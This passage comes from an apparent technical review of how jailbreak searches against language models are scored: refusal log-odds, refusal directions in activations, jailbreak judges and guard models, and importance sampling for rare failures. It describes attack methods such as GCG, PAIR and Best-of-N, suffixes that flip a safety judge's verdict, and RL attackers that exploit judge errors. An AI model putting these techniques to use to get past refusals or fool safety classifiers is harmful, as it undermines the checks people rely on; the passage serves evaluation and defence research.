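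Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies have no natural reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own replies. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would write after a different opening.

First-token dependence therefore comes from training, and developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the paper's method and 3.3 with a standard one. A model trained this way may begin to comply and then stop, so a low refusal probability at the first token is weaker evidence of how the reply will end.

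A tester could also measure later in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of a reply and reads the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate as the reply went on. A score based on these activations can change as the reply develops, like the partial-reply failure probability, but it measures how strongly the activations indicate harm, not the chance of a harmful ending.

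### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a refusal direction in each. Adding this direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal. The researchers concluded from this and related experiments that a single direction controls refusal.

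A graded measure works only if refusal becomes steadily more likely as activations move along the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that met this condition, among other requirements. In every model they tested, they found regions of such directions, spanning up to five dimensions. They also found independent directions, meaning that removing one from the activations did not change how strongly the other was present. Changes to the prompt alone could shift the activations along one of these directions. A search that monitors a single projection could therefore miss a prompt that makes refusal less likely by shifting activations along a different direction.

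Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.5, a shift of one unit along the first direction is a shift of only half a unit along the second. Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. This explains how one direction can seem sufficient when an experiment adds it to the activations, even though different directions rank prompts differently.

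The direction that separates refusals from wrong answers also depends on the method used to find it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two directions meant to separate them, using the same layer of the same model. One was the difference between two averages, and the other was learned by a classifier. Their cosine similarity was 0.46, an angle of about 63 degrees.

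The original direction also may not measure refusal alone, since Arditi and colleagues built it by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of models from five families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, which makes them almost perpendicular. *HARC* suggests that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal, whether or not the harm signal is still present.

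Reading activations may not improve much on watching whether the model refuses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 detectors with refusal on reworded harmful requests. One of them, Latent Guard, flagged harmful prompts that the models seemed to answer and that first-token refusal probability had missed (45 for Llama 3 8B, 218 for Gemma 3 12B and 143 for Qwen3 8B). But most of its additional detections were near-refusals, and such monitors did no better than refusal overall at the same false alarm rate. Every detector that did beat refusal was closely tied to the model's decision to refuse.

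### How refusal probability relates to failure probability

Suppose a tester sorts a model's replies to prompt x into refusals and everything else. Then

p(x) = R(x) · a(x) + (1 − R(x)) · b(x),

where R(x) is the probability of a refusal, a(x) is the share of refusals that still contain something harmful, and b(x) is the harmful share of the other replies. Refusal probability ranks prompts correctly if a(x) is zero and b(x) is the same positive number for every prompt. In the earlier two-prompt example, b(x) was 0.1 for one prompt and less than 0.01 for the other, which is why the ranking came out wrong.

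If a(x) is zero, p(x) can't exceed 1 − R(x), so a model that refuses a prompt 99.9 percent of the time fails on average in at most 1 of 1,000 replies. A low refusal probability is weaker evidence of danger than a high one is of safety, because b(x) can be anything from 0 to 1 and the model may rarely fail even when it rarely refuses.

### Replies that comply without doing harm

Arditi and colleagues give two examples of harmless replies that contain none of the refusal phrases. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model explained that it is round. Another, asked how to make a bomb, gave something close to a recipe for a bath bomb.

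*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* examined how often such replies distort published results. Its researchers became suspicious when they tried to reproduce a reported 43 percent success rate for a jailbreak that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and got mostly vague or incoherent replies. They collected 1,361 replies to 60 forbidden requests, using 17 jailbreaks and four models, and had five people rate each reply for how far the jailbreak had succeeded. Counting every non-refusal as a success gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

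The refusal-based measure also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 17 jailbreaks, a correlation of that size could be due to chance, so it does not establish that fewer refusals mean less harm. But a useful measure should have produced a clearly positive correlation.

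One explanation is that jailbreaks make models less capable. The researchers couldn't test this on a safety-trained model, because a poor reply could reflect either reluctance or inability. They therefore ran 37 jailbreaks in two settings where reluctance should play no part. They applied the jailbreaks to 313 forbidden requests sent to Dolphin, a model trained to answer such requests, and to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions given to GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that had produced the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. In terms of the formula, b(x) tended to fall as R(x) fell.

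The StrongREJECT scorer rates how specific and convincing a reply is, and a wrong answer can be both. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy lost among replies that do not refuse:

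tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of a set of school maths problems. PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request for another, lowered that to about 8 percent, a relative loss of 91 percent. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak avoided refusal and how much it reduced accuracy, whereas in the StrongREJECT experiments the jailbreaks that avoided refusal most often tended to reduce accuracy the most. Both results mean that refusal is a poor guide to the quality of the answer.

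The two studies disagree more sharply about PAIR, which StrongREJECT identified as one of the few effective jailbreaks. This may be because rewriting a maths problem can easily change its answer, while a request for general instructions can be reworded without changing its meaning. If so, the size of the loss depends on how exact the answer has to be.

Stronger models may lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks when allowed the most reasoning. Losses were larger on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test with agents. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion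 parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to explain it. For strong models answering factual questions, the absence of a refusal may now be a better sign of a useful answer than it was in 2024, though a model capable of a good answer can still give a vague one.

### Refusals followed by an answer

The opposite error occurs when a model refuses and then helps anyway. Geisler and colleagues sometimes saw this in successful attacks. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, Qwen 72B was asked for a script to break into a laboratory. It replied that as an AI language model it could not provide one, and then outlined the steps for getting in.

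All the usual refusal measures can misjudge a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies. The phrase search finds "As an AI" and counts a refusal. First-token log-odds can be strongly positive because the reply begins with a refusal token. A(x) is then above zero, so a high refusal probability no longer limits the failure probability. Suppose a model gives this kind of reply to one prompt 95 percent of the time, and responds to another prompt with harmless general advice without refusing. A search that minimises refusal will choose the second prompt.

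A judge can reject hollow compliance at the end of a search, but it can't catch a refusal followed by an answer unless it sees the reply. A search that uses only first-token probabilities generates no replies for the judge to check.

### Failures that do not involve refusal

Using refusal probability this way assumes that refusing is the right response. A model asked for the capital of Australia has a refusal probability near zero whether it gives the right or wrong answer. Refusal probability is also near zero when a model gives bad medical advice in reply to an ordinary question, or when an agent deletes the wrong files while doing a legitimate task. In a search for failures like these, nearly every input gets a very low refusal probability, and the small differences have no clear connection to the failure.

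Refusal can matter for false statements when the model doesn't know the answer and should say so. The small-model study of confabulation therefore compared refusals with wrong answers. But a measure that separates refusals from wrong answers does not show whether a given answer is right.

Refusal probability is almost exactly the right measure when a model is required not to refuse harmless requests. A refusal is then the failure, so the tester should search for prompts that make refusal more likely. Apart from mistakes in recognising refusals, the share of sampled replies that are refusals estimates the probability of failure.

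### Cost and guidance far from failure

First-token log-odds are useful mainly because they are fast to compute and sensitive to small changes. Like target-string likelihood, they require a single pass through the model and no generated reply. Suppose P_refusal is 0.9999, and an edit lowers the logit of the only refusal token by 1 relative to all the others. The probability falls to 0.9997, a change that would take tens of thousands of sampled replies to detect reliably, while the log-odds L fall from 9.2 to 8.2. The same edit lowers L by exactly 1 whatever the initial refusal probability, so L still provides a gradient when refusal is almost certain.

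Some evidence suggests that using refusal probability helps a search. DSN, an attack that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline, combines the usual target opening with a term that makes refusal tokens less likely. It succeeded on 40 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, as scored by HarmBench, compared with 30 percent for GCG. DSN also did better on Qwen2.5 7B, with 65 percent against 46, and on Gemma 3 12B, with 6 percent against 1. These figures compare whole attacks, so the refusal term may not account for all of the difference.

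This method saves less computation for models that reason before they answer. Their first token begins the reasoning, so a tester has to generate the reasoning before measuring refusal at the start of the answer. The refusal probability for the same prompt can also vary with the sampled reasoning. Users of a commercial service who see only text can't compute log-odds or projections, so they have to count refusals.

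Refusal log-odds are most useful at the start of a search, when the model refuses nearly everything and a judge would give almost every reply the same low score. Once the model begins to answer, reducing refusal further matters much less than what the answers contain.

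## Classifier and judge scores as search objectives

A search needs a judge to compare answers by their content. Many judges give only a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is harmful, and early in a search the verdict is nearly always "no". Testers therefore try, in several ways, to turn the judge's output into a number that is more informative than the verdict.

### Turning a verdict into a number

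HarmBench's classifier is a language model that reads a request and a reply and answers "yes" or "no". Before it answers, it computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester who has its weights can see how close the decision was. Geisler and colleagues take the most probable token that spells "yes", ignoring capitals, and the most probable token that does not. Their score is

score = σ(log P(best "yes") − log P(best alternative)),

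where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the judge's log-odds. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.3, the log-odds are log 2, or 0.69, and the score is 0.67.

The log-odds are positive exactly when the judge's greedy answer is "yes", so they are sound with respect to the judge, just as the robustness value is sound with respect to its formula. Their soundness with respect to harm depends on how accurately the judge identifies harm.

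In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, a classifier that blocks harmful text before it reaches users. The model estimates how probable the text is given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", rather than how probable each label is given the text. The score is the difference between the text's two log-probabilities, and its sign determines the verdict. Every token contributes to the score, which should make it harder for one alarming phrase to decide the outcome.

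Other judges give ratings. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has two language models rate each reply on twenty safety principles, from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (severe violation), and averages the two ratings. A tester can also train a small model, such as HarmSig in the ECHO experiment, to predict such ratings. The predictions can vary smoothly even if the ratings were whole numbers. But an average of 3 can mean that every rater gave 3, or that half gave 1 and half gave 5, and a model trained on averages can't distinguish these cases.

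### Confidence, severity and distance

Even when both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the log-odds measure confidence that a reply is a failure, while a rubric measures how severe the failure is. Suppose a requirement forbids both insults and dangerous instructions. A mild insult is certainly a failure, but not a severe one. If a reply gives instructions that might not work, it is unclear whether the reply is a failure, but the failure would be severe. A judge could reasonably give the insult a middling score if its developer meant the score to measure severity, or give the instructions one if the developer meant it to measure confidence.

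The robustness value measures the distance to a different verdict. A soup recipe and a set of dangerous instructions missing one crucial quantity may both be harmless, but the instructions are one edit away from a failure. A confident judge gives both a score near 0, so its scores don't reflect this difference.

A judge score based on only one reply also can't show how likely the model was to reply differently, since a model that nearly always refuses and one that often complies can produce the same refusal.

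Even people's ratings of harmfulness can measure how fully a model complies rather than how dangerous its reply is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance without reservations), and counted 3 or more as harmful. The raters looked at whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still get a 5.

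### Scores that are nearly always 0 or 1

Geisler and colleagues found that scores from HarmBench's judges were usually close to 0 or 1. A search guided by such scores gets little indication of whether it is moving closer to its goal, which is the same difficulty that a true-or-false flag causes in software testing.

They therefore also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. The search uses these partial scores to determine how much of each reply counts when it ranks edited prompts. It uses the first 40 tokens as long as no reply is harmful, and 80 if the first 40 tokens of a reply are already harmful. This lets it find a harmful opening before it works on the continuation.

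A judge's score for a partial reply reflects whether the text so far is harmful, not the probability that the finished reply will be a failure. An opening such as "First, collect the following" is harmless even if a harmful ending is almost certain.

Lek and colleagues examined where the jumps in a guard model's score occur. They revealed prompts (not replies) 10 percent at a time and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. If the score depended on the whole text, this probability should usually rise gradually. In WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, two of the best guard models in their tests, it often jumped from low to nearly 1 when an alarming fragment appeared. In one example the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict. The score from Lek and colleagues' own model changed more smoothly.

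Their model was also better calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. A search needs good ranking to choose between two prompts, and calibration to treat the mean score as a failure probability.

When a score has saturated near 0 or 1, a tester can use the log-odds instead, which still respond to small changes, as they do for refusal probability. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) took 30 harmful replies that HarmBench's classifier had flagged with high confidence and used GCG to add 20 tokens that lowered the log-odds, leaving the harmful text unchanged. Within 50 steps, the verdict on 21 of the 30 changed to "no". Log-odds can therefore guide a search even when scores start near 1, but in this case the search found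 replies that the judge misclassified.

Once the verdict is clear, training hardly affects the order of the log-odds, so that order may be meaningless. For a harmless example with log-odds z, the usual training loss is log(1 + e^z). This is 0.00012 at −9 and 0.000006 at −12, so moving a reply from −9 to −12 barely reduces the loss. Length or tone may determine which of two clear refusals gets the lower value.

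For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Schwinn and colleagues calculated how often a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack that produced the replies. Converting its scores to log-odds would not improve these results, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

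This was a hard test, however, because people had labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's automated judge had already scored above 0.5, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would rank correctly. The result therefore applies to the replies a search is likely to return at the end. It is much weaker evidence of how well the score guides a search while most replies are still refusals.

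### Combining several criteria

Li and colleagues summarise their twenty ratings by the mean and the maximum, and they count a reply as unsafe if the maximum is at least 4. Using the maximum is equivalent to STL's rule for "and", which takes the smallest margin. Every rating must stay below 4, and a rating of s has a margin of 4 − s, so the largest rating has the smallest margin.

The mean can rank replies in the wrong order. A reply with one rating of 5 and nineteen of 1 has a mean of 1.2 and breaks the requirement, while a reply with twenty ratings of 2 has a mean of 2 and meets it. The maximum ranks this pair correctly, but it is coarse. With two judges it can take only nine values, and it stays the same if a reply goes from a 3 on one principle to a 3 on all twenty. STL's minimum can also miss progress on one condition when another has a lower score, but it can register a difference as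 small as half a mile per hour in driving speed.

Averaging the judges' scores raises a similar problem. If one judge gives a 5 and the other a 2, the average is 3.5 and the principle passes, even though one of them found a severe violation.

Some failures require several conditions at once. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) guides a search with the probability that a reply engages with the harmful request, multiplied by a rating of how specific the reply is. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) averages two scores, one for whether the reply meets the attacker's particular goal and one for whether it violates a general content policy. STL uses the smaller of the two scores when a failure needs both conditions. The table applies these three rules to invented scores,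 where higher means closer to failure.

| Scores on the two criteria | Mean | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The mean gives 0.5 to a reply that fully meets one criterion and completely misses the other, so a search can score fairly well without finding a failure. The product gives such a reply zero. Unlike the minimum, it also rises when the higher score improves, as the last two rows show. But if one score is close to zero, the product hardly changes with the other, so it is nearly flat while the model is still refusing. Tan and colleagues' product also multiplies a probability by a degree, so a reply that certainly engages but is only half specific scores 0.5, the same as a fully specific reply with an even chance of counting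 as engagement.

Adding scores brings back the scale problem, because the score that varies most dominates the sum. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write attacks and another to resist them, using several scores for each. They rescale each score by its mean and spread within a group of attempts before adding, so the units no longer matter. When they used a plain weighted sum instead, attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded against the trained defender 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent with rescaling. But the plain-sum results had a standard deviation of 14.9 points over three training runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

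### Searches that exploit the score

Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker with reinforcement learning. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge's score for the reply is the main reward. Training then makes highly rewarded prompts more likely. Attackers trained this way tend to write nearly the same prompt repeatedly. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues explain in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) that the attacker earns no extra reward for finding a second way to make the model fail, so training reinforces the first few that work. If one of these scores well because of a judge error, the attacker will keep exploiting that error.

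Hong and colleagues added rewards for novelty and randomness. The novelty reward was higher for a prompt that shared few word sequences with earlier prompts and whose embedding was unlike theirs. The prompts became much more varied and were at least as effective, according to the toxicity classifier that supplied the reward. The method also found 196 prompts that drew replies labelled toxic from Llama 2 7B, which had produced no toxic replies in its developer's own toxicity tests.

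But the examples in the paper do not look toxic. When the attacker asked for the most important thing a child can do for a parent, the model politely called the question incoherent, and the classifier gave the reply an 85 percent probability of being toxic. Two similar replies, about becoming a doctor and about a Chinese cook, got 94 and 88 percent. Some of the other replies may have been toxic, but these examples suggest that a search rewarded for novelty will also find new kinds of judge error.

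Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI also changed the main reward. They had a language model invent many specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. The reward was the probability that a judge would answer "yes". An attacker can't satisfy many different questions with one prompt, so different goals lead to different prompts. The researchers also let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded it for using a different style or tactic each time.

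In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker succeeded on about 90 percent of test requests to GPT-4.1, as scored by HarmBench's classifier, but training still narrowed the attacks to a few ways of framing a request. They tried two recent remedies that keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They conclude that the reward probably has to measure variety in strategies, since different wordings can express the same strategy.

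They also added fixed rules to stop the models from gaming the judge. The attacker often began answering the harmful request in its own prompt, so a prompt scored zero if it contained code blocks or numbered lists that suggested this. The defender scored zero if more than 30 percent of the letters in its reply to an English request were in another script. Such rules work only for tricks that a developer has already noticed.

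### How often judges are wrong

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. They then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories, and people who labelled the new versions agreed completely with the original labels. In another test, they added harmless text before and after the unchanged replies. The table gives error rates in percent.

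| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Missed when written as stories | Missed with harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 12 | 2 | 12 | 100 |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply once harmless text surrounded it. HarmBench's classifier withstood that change, but it missed 94 percent of harmful replies when Eiras and colleagues appended much longer harmless text. With 50 harmful replies, each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points, so only large differences mean much.

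Gao compared HarmBench's classifier with three small general-purpose language models acting as judges, using 596 replies that people had labelled. The classifier found 97 percent of the harmful replies, and 84 percent of the replies it flagged were harmful. The general-purpose models were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they found only 6, 17 and 65 percent of the harmful ones. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful reply reversed 39 to 88 percent of these models' correct verdicts, but almost none of the classifier's. Gao did not tune the instructions to the general-purpose models, which may explain some of the harmful replies they missed.

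Larger models can err in the other direction. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that use specialist contexts, compared several judges with people on 20 replies and reported that GPT-5 overestimated the success rate by 25 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 15. These are net differences of only five and three replies, but all the judges overestimated the rate and agreed closely with one another.

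Schwinn and colleagues audited a much larger set of 6,642 labelled replies from four models and five attacks. StrongREJECT's judge had scored all of them above 0.5, yet people rated only 1,437, or 22 percent, as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but they also report that low ratings were the most common.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four other judges they tested did little better than guessing.

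This is hard to reconcile with the ECHO experiment, in which annotators almost exactly confirmed the success rate from HarmBench's classifier. The judges, attacks and definitions of harm all differed, and a judge's accuracy seems to depend heavily on which replies it scores. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's judge on 5.27 million replies. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25 percent for some attacks and 24 percent for some models. Changing the judge can therefore change the result of a comparison between two attacks or two models.

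Judges may also apply a requirement other than the one the tester wrote. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new context or new definitions of safety. The judges could use new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe. Lowering a speed limit in an STL formula changes every robustness value immediately, but a tester who rewrites a judge's instructions has to check that the verdicts change too.

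### Why the highest score is often an error

A search that keeps the highest of many scores selects for judge errors as well as for harm. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, and the model produces only harmless ones. The judge will still flag at least one of 100 replies 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost every time. Beyer and colleagues point out that attacks that make many attempts benefit because each attempt is another chance for a false positive. One such attack, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in a prompt and samples a reply each time. Schwinn and colleagues let it make up to 10,000 attempts per request.

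Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags 1 percent of harmless replies. If the model fails in 1 of every 2,000 replies, then 100,000 replies contain 50 real failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 5 percent of the flagged replies are real failures. If the model instead fails in 1 of every 5 replies, the same judge flags 20,000 real failures and 800 harmless replies, and about 96 percent of the flagged replies are real failures. The share of false alarms among flagged replies rises as the model gets safer, so a judge that looked reliable on an easily broken model may be nearly useless on a robust one.

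Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 replies are equally harmless and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.32 above the true value, on average. If the replies also differ in real harmfulness, with the same spread, about half of the top reply's lead over the average will be error. These figures assume random errors. A search that follows the score can produce a larger error, because it can move towards whatever the judge overrates.

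In Schwinn and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks they compared. When they multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful), Best-of-N came last.

They also found that people's ratings did not rise as the searches went on. The searches may still have made progress, because people rated only replies with high judge scores. If a search produced more and more of these replies, all roughly equally harmful, people's ratings would not rise.

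### Checking the judge

One remedy is to measure success with a judge that the search did not use. Tan and colleagues do this with two separate judges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues with HarmBench's classifier. This exposes errors specific to the judge that guided the search, such as those of the smaller judge in one of Geisler and colleagues' searches.

Comparing judges with each other can't expose errors that they share. Schwinn and colleagues took replies that every judge but one had misjudged and tested the remaining judge on them. If the errors were independent, its accuracy would have been about the same as usual. But accuracy was as low as 17 percent, although the judges were right more than half the time overall. For the same reason, combining several judges did not solve the problem, and unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong.

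People can check replies instead. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 replies by hand. That sample is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If 20 of 100 flagged replies are harmless, the true share of harmless replies could plausibly be from 13 to 29 percent. People also make some of the same mistakes as judges. Two annotators checked 80 of the replies on which Gao had reversed a judge's verdict. All 80 were still harmful, but in two cases an added refusal had misled one of the annotators.

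Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. With HarmBench's classifier, a reported rate of 60 percent would become about 50 percent. The correction is only approximate when each request has many attempts, and precision must be measured on replies from the same model under the same attack. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 5 percent chance of being correctly flagged, as in the example above, a tester would need about 14 independent flagged replies for an even chance that at least one is correct.

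They also selected the 41 of 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. This raised average accuracy to 70 percent, from either 57 or 53 percent (the paper gives both figures). That is still low, and the selection favours kinds of harm that are easy to recognise, so a model could do well on the selected requests and still produce subtle propaganda.

A tester can recalibrate a judge by having people label replies from the search at every score level and replacing each score with the share of replies at that level that were harmful. This corrects the probabilities, but it can't improve a bad ranking. It also requires labels for low-scoring replies, because the failures that the judge missed are found only there. Schwinn and colleagues left those replies out because nearly all of them would have been refusals, and labelling enough to find the exceptions would have used up their budget.

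## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Even if a judge makes no mistakes, a test that finds no failures doesn't show that a model never fails. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 independent replies and all of them are harmless. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.003. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is about 0.3 percent.

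If a tester samples n independent replies and none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so the tester needs about three million such replies to lower it to one in a million.

### What a clean result covers

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If all 1,000 replies answer the same prompt, it limits only that prompt's failure probability. If each reply answers a different prompt, drawn at random from what users send, it limits the average failure rate over users' prompts. That average can be low even if some prompts nearly always fail. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak that works 90 percent of the time, and the others never fail, the average rate is 0.009 percent. A test of 1,000 random prompts would then produce no failures 91 percent of the time.

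The bound does not apply to prompts chosen by a search, because a search uses the scores of earlier prompts to pick the next one, so its prompts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. After 1,000 unsuccessful prompts, the next one could have a much higher chance of success than 0.3 percent, because the search may have been getting closer to a successful prompt. A sample of users' prompts that produced no failures also does not show that the model is safe from an attacker, who looks for prompts that such a sample is likely to miss.

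A tester can get a valid bound on a search's success rate by treating each complete search as one trial. If the tester runs the search on 1,000 requests drawn at random from a large set and it never succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate across that set is 0.3 percent. The bound applies only to that search with those settings. Changing the search's objective can raise the success rate many times over, as Geisler and colleagues found with a defended model.

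### Importance sampling

When failures are much rarer than one in n, counting them in n replies nearly always gives zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that such a count can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling avoids this by sampling from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then correcting for the difference.

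Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the proposal model does. As before, J(x, y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability can be rewritten as

p(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · J(x, y) = Σ_y Q(y | x) · [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] · J(x, y).

The tester therefore samples k replies y₁ to y_k from the proposal model and computes

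estimate = (1/k) · Σ_i [P(y_i | x) / Q(y_i | x)] · J(x, y_i).

The ratio in square brackets is the reply's weight. Suppose the original model has two harmful replies, F with probability 0.00008 and G with probability 0.00002, so its failure probability is 0.0001. The proposal model writes F 20 percent of the time and G 10 percent of the time. The weight of F is 0.00008 / 0.2 = 0.0004, and the weight of G is 0.0002. Among 100 replies from the proposal model, we expect 20 copies of F and 10 of G, which gives

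(20 × 0.0004 + 10 × 0.0002) / 100 = 0.0001.

With 100 replies from the original model, there would be a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure at all.

The proposal model has to produce every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose it still writes G 10 percent of the time but writes F only once in a million replies. F then has a weight of 80, but 99.99 percent of samples of 100 replies don't contain it. Those samples give estimates of around 0.00002, while the few that contain F give about 0.8. The estimate is unbiased, because its average over all possible samples is exactly 0.0001, the true value. But nearly every tester would get a number five times too low and have no sign of the error.

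The ideal proposal model would write only the original model's failures, in their original proportions (here, 80 percent F and 20 percent G). Every reply would have a weight of 0.0001, so a single reply would give the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing the failure probability.

### First tests on small transformers

Wu and Hilton's paper was the first formal treatment of this problem for language models. In their setting, the prompt is random and the model always outputs its most probable next token, so they estimate a probability over prompts instead of over replies. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs one particular token.

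"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, it ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model. It then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about 65,000 model runs, too few for direct sampling to work.

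Two of the methods use importance sampling. One treats each position in the input separately and uses the gradient to favour tokens expected to raise the logit of the chosen output token. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, with steps adapted from GCG, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, estimate the probability of failure from the model's logits or activations, without searching for inputs that fail. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would be zero. The other splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, which can stand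 in for real ones if the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the loss

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. The table shows average losses over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
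| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

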